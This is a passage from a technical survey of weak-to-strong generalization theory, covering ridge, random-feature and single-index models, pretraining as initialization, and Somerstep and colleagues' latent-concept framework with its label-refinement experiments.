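When α = 2 and r = 1/2, the best z is 1/3, so with 1,000 true labels a well-tuned model fits about 10 directions, and its error falls as n^(−2/3). A supervisor with too small a penalty might fit about 1,000 directions. Its error then doesn't fall as n grows, because noise increases along with the data. A student can achieve n^(−2/3) if it has at least as many weak labels as the supervisor had true ones and a penalty that restricts it to about 10 directions. When r is at most 1, as it is here, no method can guarantee a faster rate from n true labels.

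Wu, Chen and colleagues show that a student can always improve on its supervisor's scaling exponent when the supervisor is badly tuned and noise dominates its error, but never when the supervisor is optimally tuned. They attribute the difference between their result and the negative result of Ildiz and colleagues to regularization and overparameterization, but the benchmarks also differ. Ildiz and colleagues compare training on weak labels with training on true labels, while Wu, Chen and colleagues compare the student with its supervisor. In the random-feature model, the best exponent is the same for true and weak labels, so neither analysis shows weak labels improving on the best scaling law available from true labels.

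A student can also improve the exponent when the supervisor's error comes mostly from bias, even if the true labels contain no noise. This requires r above 1/2, a student wider than its supervisor, and certain combinations of width, penalty and number of labels. The improvement disappears if both networks are extremely wide or if weak labels are unlimited.

Wu, Chen and colleagues found that their error formulas closely matched the measured errors on both simulated data and images of handwritten digits.

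### Too few or too many weak labels

Zeinalpour and Najafi study ridgeless students and supervisors of equal size, where a limited number of weak labels takes the place of the ridge penalty. With p features and m weak labels, the student's weight vector is the projection of the supervisor's weight vector onto the span of the student's m training inputs. The student can improve on the supervisor only if m is less than p, because otherwise it copies the supervisor exactly.

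If every direction had the same variance, the student could improve on its supervisor only if the supervisor did worse than always predicting zero, as in Xu and colleagues' ridge example. When the variances follow a power law, the student tends to keep a larger share of the high-variance directions. The expected shares still add up to m, and the student does not fully keep even the leading direction.

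The decay exponent α determines whether this helps. The model assumes true weights of similar size in every direction, so most of the signal is in the leading directions. With many features, the supervisor's error is almost entirely noise, with mean square N. The student can't resolve the many weak directions that contain most of this noise, but it fits the noise anyway, and some of it ends up in directions that matter. When m is large but still far below p, the formulas give

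Gain ≈ (2 − α)N − c·m^(1 − α), where c = [(π/α)/sin(π/α)]^α

The last term is the signal lost for lack of labels. With α = 1.8 and enough labels to make that term negligible, the student's error is about 80% of its supervisor's. With α = 2.2 it is 120%. Setting the gain to zero gives the minimum number of labels for α below 2:

m ≈ [c/((2 − α)N)]^(1/(α − 1))

This approximation applies when noise is low. At α = 1.8, halving the noise makes the minimum about 2.4 times as large, because there is less noise to remove and a smaller loss of signal is enough to cancel the benefit of removing it.

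Suppose m is a fixed share of p. If α is at most 2, the student gains at every share below 100%. If α is between 2 and about 2.41, the student gains only when the share is above a critical value. The theory is incomplete for larger α. Zeinalpour and Najafi compared their predictions with simulations using 400 features and 200 true labels.

| α | Noise variance | Predicted m for a gain | Simulated m for a gain |
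|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.5 | 16–399 | 18–399 |
| 1.8 | 2 | 1–399 | 1–399 |
| 2.2 | 0.5 | 34–399 | 39–399 |
| 2.2 | 2 | 1–3 and 29–399 | 1–2 and 30–399 |

The supervisors in these simulations are poor. At a noise variance of 2 and α = 2.2, the same theory puts the supervisor's error at about 4, while the target's variance is about 1.5. Always predicting zero would give a much lower error, which helps explain why one or two weak labels are enough for a gain. At the lower noise level, the supervisor's error is still between about half and two thirds of the target's variance. The gain also shrinks to zero as m approaches 400, a pattern that Zeinalpour and Najafi compare to results from distilling language models.

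Moniri and Hassani treat the information lost by a student with few labels as a harm that a larger penalty has to offset. Zeinalpour and Najafi show that losing information can itself produce the gain. The two conclusions are compatible because Moniri and Hassani give all directions the same variance, so a shortage of labels can't suppress noise more than signal.

### Limited labels and limited width together

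Zeinalpour and Najafi also analyse a student with more features than its supervisor. They use Medvedev and colleagues' linear random-feature model but train the student to convergence. The labels are noiseless, and the supervisor's only defect is again its small number of features.

In one example, inputs have 400 coordinates, of which 20 carry the signal. The supervisor has 16 random features and the student has 320. The theory predicts a gain for 45 to 143 weak labels, no gain for 144 to 648, and a gain again for any larger number. The student's error rises sharply near 320 labels, where there are as many labels as student features.

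Below 320 labels, the label count limits how much of the supervisor's function the student can copy. Above 320, the student's width is the limit. Its features can't represent every linear function of 400 coordinates, so more labels make its fit more accurate but never make it an exact copy. Zeinalpour and Najafi call the scarcer resource the active bottleneck. That resource has to be large enough for the student to learn the signal and small enough that the student doesn't copy all of the supervisor's error.

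They also derive a minimum width. Let ϑ be the fraction of coordinates that carry the signal, and let ρ be the supervisor's number of features divided by the number of coordinates. The student's own ratio of features to coordinates must be greater than

ϑ + Λ, where Λ = ϑ − ρ if ρ < ϑ, and Λ = (1 − ϑ)(ρ − ϑ)/(1 − ρ) if ρ > ϑ

This minimum is always above ρ, so the student must be wider than its supervisor. In the example, the minimum is 0.06, or 24 features. With unlimited labels, any width from 25 to 399 features gives a gain, and a student with 400 or more features copies its supervisor.

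### Different ways to filter the same error

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Strong Model?*, describe these mechanisms collectively as spectral denoising. They analyse linear models trained with a single pass of stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after each example. Such a model mostly learns the directions whose feature variance is above a cutoff, and leaves its weights almost unchanged along the rest. The cutoff is roughly inversely proportional to the number of examples.

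The bound on the student's error has three parts: a mismatch between the two models' features, the supervisor noise that gets through to the student, and the error from the student's own incomplete training. More training reduces the last part but lets more noise through.

A ridge penalty, early stopping and a shortage of labels act as similar filters. When the features' variances differ, all three preserve high-variance directions better than low-variance ones. They therefore work best when the target depends mainly on high-variance directions and the supervisor's error is mostly elsewhere. A shortage of labels is a less precise filter than the other two, because the student fits unresolved noise and spreads it into the directions it keeps. This is why a ridgeless student with α above 2 needs so many labels, even though its supervisor's error is mostly in low-variance directions.

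Wu, Zhang and colleagues describe a different effect, which occurs when a strong model supervises a weak one. The strong model's labels contain less noise than the original data, so the student can learn weak directions that noise would otherwise hide. Like Ildiz and colleagues, they compare this with training on true labels, and the effect doesn't explain how a student outperforms its supervisor.

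### When the student has to be stronger

Whether the student needs an advantage over its supervisor depends on the source of the supervisor's error. A student with the same features can remove some of the error caused by noisy labels or a poorly chosen penalty, as Moniri and Hassani's ridge students and Zeinalpour and Najafi's equal-sized students do. Wu, Zhang and colleagues extend their denoising account to students identical to their supervisors. In Wu, Chen and colleagues' model, a student with unlimited weak labels must even be narrower than its supervisor, because only its width then limits how much noise it copies.

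If the supervisor is the best function of its features, no student with the same features can do better. The student therefore needs features its supervisor lacks to produce the early-stopping gains found by Medvedev and colleagues and by Oliveira and Paquette, the bias reduction in Wu, Chen and colleagues' model, and the gains of Zeinalpour and Najafi's wider student. A weighted penalty is an intermediate case, because the student can have the same features as its supervisor but needs better information about which ones matter.

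Gains that don't depend on the student having an advantage over the supervisor are also the easiest to get by other means, such as tuning the supervisor. In both Moniri and Hassani's model and Zeinalpour and Najafi's equal-sized model, the student could not improve on a supervisor trained with an optimal ridge penalty. An experiment with a badly tuned supervisor can therefore produce a sizeable gain that has nothing to do with the stronger model's knowledge. Tuning the supervisor carefully before measuring the gain would help rule this out.

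## Proofs in which the student's features are trained

The ridge and random-feature models explain how a student with suitable fixed features filters out its supervisor's errors, but not where those features come from. Proofs about trained features are harder because the loss is no longer convex in the weights, so the result depends on where training starts and when it stops. Moniri and Hassani analysed a single gradient step of a nonlinear model. Other proofs cover training over many steps, with or without pretraining.

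### Learning a hard feature from easy examples

In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun train a student from random weights. Each input has three patches in random order. Two carry signals about the class, like the face and tail in a photograph of a dog, and the third is pure noise, like the grass. An easy signal always looks the same for a given class, while a hard signal appears with a random sign, so class 1 may show either ν or −ν.

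The supervisor is a linear convolutional network, which multiplies every patch by the same weight vector and adds up the results. Hard signals of opposite sign cancel, so it learns only the easy ones and guesses when both signals are hard. In the paper's simulation, 40% of inputs had two easy signals, 30% had one of each kind, and 30% had two hard signals. Guessing on the last group should give an accuracy of 85%, and the supervisor's accuracy was 85.1%.

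The student is a two-layer ReLU network that trains only its first layer. Some of its units can respond to ν and others to −ν. It learns both responses from the mixed inputs, which the supervisor labels correctly because of the easy signal. In the simulation, a third of hard patches came from mixed inputs. The rest came from inputs with two hard signals, which the supervisor labeled correctly half the time. Correct labels on hard patches therefore outnumbered wrong ones two to one, and the student could learn a signal that its supervisor had missed.

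With relatively few weak labels, the student eventually fits all of them, including the wrong ones, by memorizing the noise patches. Whether it also learns the hard signals depends on

n·p²·‖ν‖⁴/(σ⁴d)

where n is the number of weak labels, p the share of mixed inputs, ‖ν‖ the length of the hard signal, σ² the noise variance per coordinate and d the number of coordinates in a patch. Above one constant, the student's error is close to zero. Below another, the student is wrong on at least 12% of the inputs with two hard signals. The supervisor is wrong on 50% of them, so the theorem doesn't rule out a gain even there. In the simulation, this quantity was about 0.5 with 75 labels, and the student only matched its supervisor. With 2,000 labels it was 13.5, and the student did better.

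With far more labels, the student learns the signals before it memorizes the noise. Oh, Song and Yun prove that at a suitable stopping time it predicts the true class of every training input, even where the weak label is wrong. With 20,000 labels, accuracy in the simulation rose to nearly 100% and then fell as training continued. Their informal explanation for the fall is that each gradient step weights an example by 1/(1 + e^m), where m is large and positive if the student confidently agrees with the label. If m reaches 3 for correct labels and −3 for wrong ones, the weights are 0.05 and 0.95. Wrong labels on hard patches are half as common as correct ones, so their combined weight is then about ten times as large.

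A test on pairs of handwritten digits, some dimmed to 2% of their brightness to make them hard, showed a similar rise and fall. The student was 1.4 points behind its supervisor with 500 weak labels, 2.4 points ahead with 1,000 and 0.7 ahead with 2,500. But the standard deviation of the student's accuracy over five runs was between one and four points, so this is weak evidence for the pattern.

### Single-index models and the starting point

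The easy signals let this student make progress from random weights, but some targets lack such signals. In a single-index model, the target is y = f(v·x), where v is a unit vector and f is a fixed curve, so it depends on the input x only through one direction. The main task is to find v among all directions in d dimensions.

The student's alignment m is the cosine of the angle between its direction and v. A random direction typically has an alignment of about 1/√d, or 0.01 if d is 10,000. When m is small, the average gradient step on Gaussian inputs pulls the student towards v with a strength roughly proportional to m^(k − 1), where k is the information exponent of f. This exponent is 1 if f has an overall linear trend, 2 if it has only a quadratic one, and at least 3 if it has neither.

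The function f(z) = z³ − 3z has an exponent of 3, so the pull is proportional to m², the square of the alignment. Raising the alignment from 0.01 to 0.5 makes the pull 2,500 times as strong. Each step also has a random component that depends on the particular example and is about the same size at both alignments. From a good starting point, the pull is strong enough to overcome this randomness and improve the alignment, which strengthens the next pull. The pull is too weak to do this when training starts from a random point.

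Weak labels pull the student towards the supervisor's direction instead of the correct direction, v. If the supervisor's alignment with v is 0.5, half of that pull is along v. A student that already has some alignment with both directions can therefore amplify the correct part of a poor supervisor's signal, though it also moves towards the supervisor's error.

### Pretraining as a starting point

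*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a theory of pretraining. The inputs are Gaussian with extra variance λ in one direction, which is partly aligned with v. Pretraining is principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variance in unlabelled inputs. The student starts from this direction, and the weak labels determine its sign. Student, supervisor and target all have the form f(w·x), with the same f, whose exponent is at least 3. The student takes one gradient step per weakly labelled example and rescales w to length 1 after each step. The number of examples is proportional to d, and the step size is δ/d for a constant δ.

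Without pretraining, this student fails even with true labels. Yao and colleagues adapt an earlier result to show that its distance from the target stays essentially unchanged as d grows. But the failure depends on the number of labels. Awano and Suzuki (2026) note in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that about d^(k − 1) examples are enough to learn from a random start on Gaussian inputs with no favoured direction. If d is 1,000 and k is 3, that is about a million examples.

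With pretraining, the proof uses a region around the target in which the loss on true labels is curved like a bowl. Let μ measure the curvature, and let φ be the largest difference between the average gradients on weak and true labels. At a distance D from the target, the bowl pulls the student inwards with a strength of at least μD, and the supervisor's bias can oppose this by at most φ. If τ is the alignment at the edge of the region, the expected squared distance after T steps is at most

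a(2 − 2τ) + (1 − a)(7δG/μ + 2φ²/μ²), where a = (1 − δμ/d)^T

plus a term that vanishes as d grows. G limits the size of the gradients. The first bracket is the squared distance at the edge of the region, and the second is a floor set by the randomness of the steps and the supervisor's bias.

This theorem bounds the student's distance from the target, but it doesn't show that training on weak labels produces a gain. If the supervisor's direction is inside the region, the true gradient at that direction is at most φ, because the weak-label gradient there is zero. The curvature then implies that the supervisor's squared distance from the target is at most φ²/μ², and the theorem's bound for the student is at least twice that. If the supervisor is outside the region, the student is closer to the target, but it was already closer before training began.

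The simulations have a similar problem, because the students that started with an alignment of 0.7 or 0.9 were already ahead of the supervisor, whose alignment was 0.5. A more informative student started at about 0.4 and still overtook its supervisor at suitable step sizes. If the student's initial error is perpendicular to the supervisor's, the direction halfway between the two has an alignment of 0.9/√2.4, or 0.58, which is higher than either the student's or the supervisor's. A student can pass through such directions as it learns to copy its supervisor, so stopping early helps. With longer training, the students' errors drifted back towards the supervisor's.

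The region in the proof is also very small. Yao and colleagues calculate radii of 0.6, 2.7 and 6.1 degrees for three choices of f. Only the 0.6-degree example, a tanh curve with its linear part removed, has an exponent of at least 3. Pretraining must therefore bring the student very close to the answer before it is trained on any labels. In that example, λ is 0.05, and the theorem's conditions require millions of unlabelled examples per input dimension. In simulations, however, the region extended to about 50 degrees.

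Yao and colleagues also tested 154 versions of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, saved at different stages of pretraining. Models with about a billion parameters supplied 4,000 weak labels for which of two replies was more helpful or more harmless. Students from the earliest stages, such as the first 15 versions of Pythia, failed to beat their supervisors, but later ones did, and their accuracy then levelled off.

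Over the first 50 versions, the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on true labels accounted for 44% to 90% of the variation in the students' accuracy, depending on the model and dataset. Pretraining loss accounted for 26% to 45%. The students were also linear heads on frozen models, so the classifier was close to their strong ceiling, and a strong relationship between the two accuracies is unsurprising. The experiment is good evidence that pretraining supplies useful features, but it doesn't test how training on weak labels changes those features.

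### Drawing out knowledge without losing other abilities

Burns and colleagues suggested that fine-tuning makes concepts from pretraining more salient. Awano and Suzuki formalize this idea for a reward model, a network that scores a chatbot's replies. The true reward is a sum of single-index functions, one per task, each of which depends on its input only through the projection onto one direction. From pretraining, the student knows which s-dimensional subspace contains the direction for each task, but for the target task it does not know which direction within the subspace is correct.

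The student is a two-layer network with a separate group of units for each task, and the target task's units start in random directions within their subspace. The supervisor is a smaller two-layer network that contains no information about the other tasks, and its units must all point almost exactly in the target direction. The student generates its own inputs, almost all in the target subspace, and the supervisor scores them. The training procedure clips each score y to a small range and replaces it with y·e^y. The student then takes one gradient step on its first layer for each input.

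Theorem 1 states that after about s^(3/2) steps, a constant fraction of the target units are closely aligned with the target direction. Knowing the subspace strengthens the signal by raising the typical starting alignment, from 0.03 to 0.09 in the paper's simulation, where d is 1,024 and s is 128. Transforming the scores has a larger effect. The target function has an exponent of 4, which would normally make the pull proportional to m³, where m is the alignment. But y·e^y contains a y² term, and squaring the target function produces a quadratic trend, which makes the pull proportional to m. Ignoring constants, this makes the pull 128 times as strong at the start.

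A pull proportional to the alignment m increases it by the same percentage at each step. In the simulation, suitably initialized target units reached an alignment of about 0.95 within 10,000 steps. According to the theory, training without knowledge of the subspace or the transformation would take about d³ steps, or a billion.

Awano and Suzuki also prove that units for the other tasks nearly keep their directions if they overlap little with the target subspace and those tasks have enough units. They contrast this with ordinary fine-tuning on true scores for the target task, using inputs from all d dimensions. In the simulation, the directions for the two tasks had an alignment of 0.3, so the second task's units were better aligned with the target than most of the target's own units, and the m³ pull on them was stronger. After 20 million steps of ordinary fine-tuning, the second task's units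 had an alignment of about 0.8 with the target and had largely lost their original direction, while the target units had still not converged. With the weak-label procedure, the second task's units stayed almost perfectly aligned with their own direction.

The two procedures differ in their inputs, the transformation of the scores, and the source of the labels. Nothing in the proof suggests that true scores would do worse than weak ones under the same procedure, since a perfect supervisor would only reduce the student's final error. The comparison therefore supports choosing inputs related to the task and transforming the scores, rather than preferring weak labels. Awano and Suzuki attribute the difference in results to the algorithms and expect that explicit regularization could prevent the forgetting.

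The theorem doesn't establish a gain on the target task either. The alignment error it guarantees for the student is never smaller than the supervisor's. The student's advantage is that it also contains information about the other tasks, but using this to predict rewards better requires suitable second-layer weights, which the proof does not cover. Fitting those weights to the supervisor's scores by ridge regression would push the other tasks' weights towards zero. Awano and Suzuki suggest penalizing changes to the second layer to avoid this.

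### The reach of the proofs and the role of misfit

Whether pretraining is necessary depends on the task and on the number of labels. Oh, Song and Yun's student gains without it because the easy signals guide its training in the right direction, and Zeinalpour and Najafi's result requires neither pretraining nor a larger student. Yao and colleagues acknowledge such cases and limit their claim of necessity to language models. Their theorem supports a narrower claim, that a randomly initialized student cannot learn a target with no linear or quadratic trend when the number of labels is only proportional to the number of dimensions.

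All of these networks have at most two layers, and their data consist of Gaussian variables and a few chosen signals. The proofs also need small step sizes, of order 1/d for Yao and colleagues and s^(−3/2) for most of Awano and Suzuki's training. In Yao and colleagues' simulations, step sizes above about 0.01 destroyed the alignment of even the best-initialized students, so this restriction matters in practice too.

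None of the proofs uses misfit. In Yao and colleagues' model, the student can copy its supervisor exactly because both have the same form. The student in Oh, Song and Yun's model can too, because the identity ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z lets pairs of ReLU units reproduce a linear network. Any gain in these two models therefore depends on the path that training takes and where it ends. Awano and Suzuki's loss rewards correlation with the transformed scores and doesn't penalize the distance between the two models' predictions.

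One can still measure misfit in these models. When Oh, Song and Yun's student is almost perfect, it is about 15 percentage points more accurate than its supervisor and disagrees with it on about 15% of new inputs. This match is not evidence for the misfit theory, because a perfect student disagrees with its supervisor exactly where the supervisor is wrong, whatever mechanism made it perfect.

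## Weak-to-strong training as transfer of a latent concept

The theories covered so far explain how a student that fits its supervisor's labels can improve on the supervisor. In *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024) argue that fitting the labels is a poor method. In their account, the strong model already learned how to do the task in pretraining, along with many other behaviours. The weak labels show which behaviour people want but also contain the supervisor's mistakes, so it is better to use them only to identify the behaviour and let the strong model carry it out.

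One of their tasks is to teach a model to talk like a pirate. When the researchers asked the small model Falcon-7B who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, it answered in pirate style but named John Wayne instead of Paul Newman. The student should learn the pirate style but not the factual mistake.

### A mixture of hidden concepts

A latent concept is a hidden variable that determines how a model responds, such as a persona or a task. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) proposed that language models infer such a concept from their prompt. Somerstep and colleagues simplify this to a regression problem in which each concept k is a linear function with weights β_k. Before fine-tuning, the strong model's outputs follow

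P(y | x) = Σ α_k · N(y; β_k·x, σ²)

where α_k is the probability of concept k and N is the normal density with the given mean and variance. The vectors β_k have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, and the coordinates of x are uniform between −1 and 1. The model's average prediction is β₀·x, where β₀ = Σ α_k β_k.

The target is a single concept with weights β* and pretraining probability α*. A noisy supervisor produces labels from this concept with extra noise of variance σ′². A biased supervisor uses weights β_w instead of β*. The paper assumes that β_w is perpendicular to every wrong concept and that c = β_w·β* is between 0 and 1.

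### What plain fine-tuning leaves behind

Somerstep and colleagues represent plain fine-tuning as linear regression on the weak labels, with a penalty η for moving away from β₀. The penalty stands for the fact that fine-tuning is usually short or changes only some of the weights. With a biased supervisor, the trained weights are on average

γβ_w + (1 − γ)β₀, where γ = 1/(1 + η)

Let e_w and e₀ be the squared distances of β_w and β₀ from β*. Mean squared prediction errors are a third of such distances, so the distances can serve as errors here. The student's error is then at least

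γ²e_w + (1 − γ)²e₀ + 2γ(1 − γ)(1 − α*)(1 − c)

The paper's formula includes only half of the last term, but it is still a valid lower bound. No term is negative, so the error can't reach zero, however many weak labels are used, unless the supervisor or the original model was already perfect. A noisy supervisor does less harm because regression without a penalty averages the noise away, though this takes more labels than it would if they were clean.

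Plain fine-tuning can still produce a gain, even though this result shows that it doesn't converge to the target. Suppose there are two equally likely concepts, β* and β₂, and the supervisor's weights are 0.8β* + 0.6u, where u is perpendicular to both. The supervisor's error is 0.4 and the original strong model's is 0.5. With γ = 1/2, the student's error is 0.275, lower than either. In this model, a small enough penalty produces a gain whenever β_w has length 1 and the supervisor is imperfect.

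### Refining the labels

If the learner knew the concepts, it could replace the weak labels with the closest weighted average of the concepts' predictions. In the example, this gives 0.9β* + 0.1β₂, with an error of only 0.02. Proposition 3.4 bounds the remaining error by the part of the supervisor's error that points from the target towards other mixtures of concepts.

The paper describes this part as much smaller than the whole error. That is true of random noise, since at most about (K − 1)/n of it remains with K concepts and n labels, but it need not be true of bias. If the supervisor's only fault is predicting half of the target (β_w = 0.5β*), the correction removes half of the error with two concepts and only a tenth with ten.

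In practice, nobody can read a language model's concepts directly. Somerstep and colleagues instead use in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. They put a few weakly labelled examples before each new question, let the original strong model answer it, and fine-tune the strong model on these refined answers. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) developed a similar method at the same time, using four randomly chosen weak examples as the prompt.

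The analysis assumes that the strong model treats the m examples in the prompt as independent and updates its concept weights by Bayes's rule:

new weight of k ∝ α_k · Π exp(−(y′_j − β_k·x_j)²/(2σ²))

where the product runs over the examples and y′_j is the j-th weak label. Theorem 4.3 bounds the final student's expected error, up to a constant, by

dσ²/n + Σ (α_k/α*)·e^(−mρ)

where d is the number of input coordinates, n is the number of refined labels, and the sum runs over the wrong concepts. The rate ρ is c²/(36σ²) for a biased supervisor and 1/(16(σ² + σ′²)) for a noisy one. A worse supervisor means that the prompt needs more examples, but it leaves no permanent error.

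The formula for a biased supervisor fails when σ is very small. It would make the second term vanish even with one example, but a single input can make the wrong concept look closer no matter how little noise there is. The exponential form is well supported. *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (2023) proves that the evidence for wrong concepts shrinks exponentially with the number of examples, at a rate set by the smallest KL divergence between the right concept and a wrong one. Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, also find that uncertainty about the type of task disappears exponentially fast.

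### Two concepts and Bayes's rule

Suppose the task is to judge whether statements are true. The strong model has two concepts that could explain the labels: A, the statement is true, and B, most people believe it. A and B give opposite answers on half the statements. The model starts with a weight of 0.1 on A and 0.9 on B, and it assumes that labels match the labeller's concept 90% of the time.

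An example on which A and B agree leaves the weights unchanged. Where they disagree, a label that matches A multiplies the odds of A by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and a label that matches B divides them by 9.

Suppose two supervisors are each wrong on 30% of statements. The first makes its errors evenly across all statements. In ten typical examples, five are informative, and on average 3.5 of these match A and 1.5 match B, so the odds of A rise by a factor of 9². The second has learned popular misconceptions, and all its errors are on statements where A and B disagree. Of its five informative examples, two match A and three match B, so the odds of A fall by a factor of 9.

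| Weak examples | Weight on A, no label errors | Weight on A, errors spread evenly | Weight on A, errors all match B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| 10 | >0.99 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| 20 | >0.99 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

The table uses the average number of matches, but the number would vary between prompts. If the errors are evenly spread, the strong model needs more examples to infer the right concept, but it can then label statements better than its supervisor did. If the errors come from the misconceptions, refinement does harm because the strong model infers B and mislabels half of the statements, compared with the supervisor's 30%. Further examples make it more certain of the wrong concept. This happens whenever the labels match B on more than half of the disagreements.

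The general rule is Berk's 1966 theorem, summarized in *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026). If none of a learner's hypotheses is exactly right, its beliefs concentrate on those with the smallest KL divergence from the distribution that produced the data. A learner with flawed synthetic data therefore approaches the best description of that data, which may not be the best description of the world, as *Foundations of Bayesian Learning from Synthetic Data* (2020) points out.

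Somerstep and colleagues' theorem excludes this failure by assuming that β_w is perpendicular to the wrong concepts. Without that assumption, the log-odds of the right concept over concept k change by an average of (β_w·β* − β_w·β_k)/(3σ²) per example. A supervisor with weights 0.4β* + 0.6β₂ would lead the student to β₂, while a far less accurate one with weights 0.05β* would eventually lead it to β*. So the supervisor's weights need to resemble the right concept more than any wrong one.

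An appendix extends the result to a model of text. The extension requires the concepts to differ in the weak data by more than the supervisor differs from the strong model's version of the right concept, with an allowance for the separators between examples. Somerstep and colleagues again need an assumption to rule out a supervisor whose text looks as if it came from a wrong concept.

Real language models may not follow Bayes's rule closely. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (2026) had models recommend flights to users with hidden preferences. Fine-tuning on an ideal Bayesian model's outputs produced nearly Bayesian behaviour, but fine-tuning on the correct answers did not. *Zero-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) got strong performance starting from prompts with random or invalid labels, which suggests that a model can recognize a task from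 the questions and the answer format. In Somerstep and colleagues' regression model, by contrast, only the labels can reveal the concept.

### Pirates, mathematics and biographies

In the pirate experiment, four small models (Falcon-7B, Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and a Gemma model) each answered 100 questions in pirate style. GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini were the students. GPT-4o then scored the students' answers to 100 questions from each of two benchmarks, rating content and pirate style each from 1 to 10.

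Plain fine-tuning lowered content scores substantially below those of the original strong models. In one case, GPT-3.5-Turbo could list rhymes for "instruct" before training on Falcon's answers, but afterwards gave a pirate greeting and no rhymes. With refined labels, made using five weak examples per prompt, content scores were close to or above those of the original models.

Somerstep and colleagues also compared refinement with two methods based on proposals by Burns and colleagues. Bootstrapping trains GPT-3.5-Turbo on the weak labels and then GPT-4o-mini on GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers. The other method is a substitute for their confidence term. The researchers couldn't change the loss for these commercial models, so they included each question twice, once with the supervisor's answer and once with the student's own. These are GPT-4o-mini's scores, averaged over the four supervisors:

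| Method | TruthfulQA content | TruthfulQA style | AlpacaEval content | AlpacaEval style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refined labels | 7.3 | 7.3 | 8.2 | 5.7 |
| Bootstrapping | 3.8 | 7.3 | 5.2 | 7.0 |
| Both sets of answers | 6.9 | 3.8 | 8.1 | 2.8 |

Refinement gave the best combination but didn't transfer the style completely. On AlpacaEval, bootstrapping had a higher style score than refinement with three of the four supervisors. Style scores improved in a variant where the strong model first describes the style in one sentence and then answers with that description in its instructions.

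On two sets of math word problems, GSM8K and MATH, plain fine-tuning often made GPT-3.5-Turbo substantially less accurate than it was before, while fine-tuning on refined labels made it more accurate. For GPT-4o-mini, refined labels were better than weak ones but brought only limited gains. A third task, explaining science through analogies, gave results similar to those of the pirate experiment.

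In the last experiment, the researchers inserted factual errors into biographies of 52 women in male-dominated jobs. The aim was for the student to write about women more often without learning the errors. Fine-tuning on these biographies raised the share of GPT-3.5-Turbo's stories that were about women from 71% to 100%, but lowered its accuracy score from 8.97 to 7.80. When GPT-3.5-Turbo corrected each biography before fine-tuning, the share was 96% and the accuracy score was 9.03. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy score fell from 8.76 to 6.81 with the uncorrected biographies and was 8.77 with the corrected ones. The accuracy test covered the same 52 women, so it mainly measured whether the student had memorized the false claims.

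In this task, the strong model also selected the wrong concept in one case. Somerstep and colleagues report that when they asked it to infer the values behind the biographies, it picked up harmful values from the false claims, which misrepresented the women's achievements. They therefore had it correct the biographies one at a time.

The experiments are good evidence that refined labels preserve a strong model's abilities better than weak labels do, but they are weaker evidence for the Bayesian explanation. The strong model writes the refined answers itself, so training on them should do little damage to its knowledge, whether or not it arrived at the style by Bayesian inference.

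### Why the misfit theorems still hold

Charikar and colleagues proved that plain fitting produces a gain at least as large as the misfit, while Somerstep and colleagues proved that plain fitting falls short. The results are compatible because they assume different student classes. The table again uses the supervisor with weights 0.8β* + 0.6u.

| Student | Learned weights | Error | Misfit | Gain |
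|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any linear function, no penalty | 0.8β* + 0.6u | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Any linear function, γ = 1/2 | 0.65β* + 0.25β₂ + 0.3u | 0.275 | 0.175 | 0.125 |
| Linear head on features β*·x and β₂·x | 0.8β* | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Weighted averages of the two concepts | 0.9β* + 0.1β₂ | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Refined labels, many examples | β* | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Somerstep and colleagues' negative result concerns students that can learn any linear function, including the supervisor's. Such a student copies its supervisor and gains nothing when trained without a penalty. The misfit inequality doesn't apply when a penalty is added, and in this setting the gain is smaller than the misfit.

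The linear head also trains directly on the weak labels, but it removes 90% of the supervisor's error because its features leave out u. Charikar and colleagues describe this situation. The class of weighted averages meets their conditions too, so Proposition 3.4 relies on the same geometry as the misfit theorem.

The kind of error in the supervisor's labels also matters. A student that can represent a systematic error eventually learns it, but random errors can average out, as they do for Somerstep and colleagues' noisy supervisor and Wu and Sahai's student.

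The two groups also judge success differently. Somerstep and colleagues count a gain as success only if the student also outperforms the same strong model given no weak supervision. A student can gain and still fail this test if fine-tuning damages abilities it already had. The stricter test makes most sense for chat models that can already attempt the task, because a classifier whose final layer is untrained has no comparable starting performance.

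### Extensions and counterevidence

Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, extend the model to nonlinear concepts and to targets that mix several concepts. They conclude that refinement also leaves a permanent error, because with a fixed number of examples in each prompt, some weight stays on wrong concepts no matter how many refined labels are collected. The earlier theorem avoids this only by letting the number of examples per prompt grow.

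Somerstep and colleagues propose a procedure, which they describe as idealized, that does converge to the target. It estimates the concepts from the strong model's own outputs, estimates how often each one occurs from the weak data, and matches the two sets. It requires the supervisor's version of each concept to be closer to the correct counterpart than to any other, so it would also fail if the supervisor imitated a wrong concept. In a small experiment with a pirate persona, they grouped GPT-4o-mini's outputs into clusters and fine-tuned it on the cluster closest to the weak data. The student learned the persona without losing accuracy, while refinement transferred the persona incompletely.

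*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) supports the concern about systematic errors without using latent concepts. It analyses ridgeless regression on data with misleading correlations. Enough weak labels always produce a gain if the correlations are equally common in the supervisor's labelled data and the student's unlabelled data, but otherwise even unlimited weak labels can fail to produce one.

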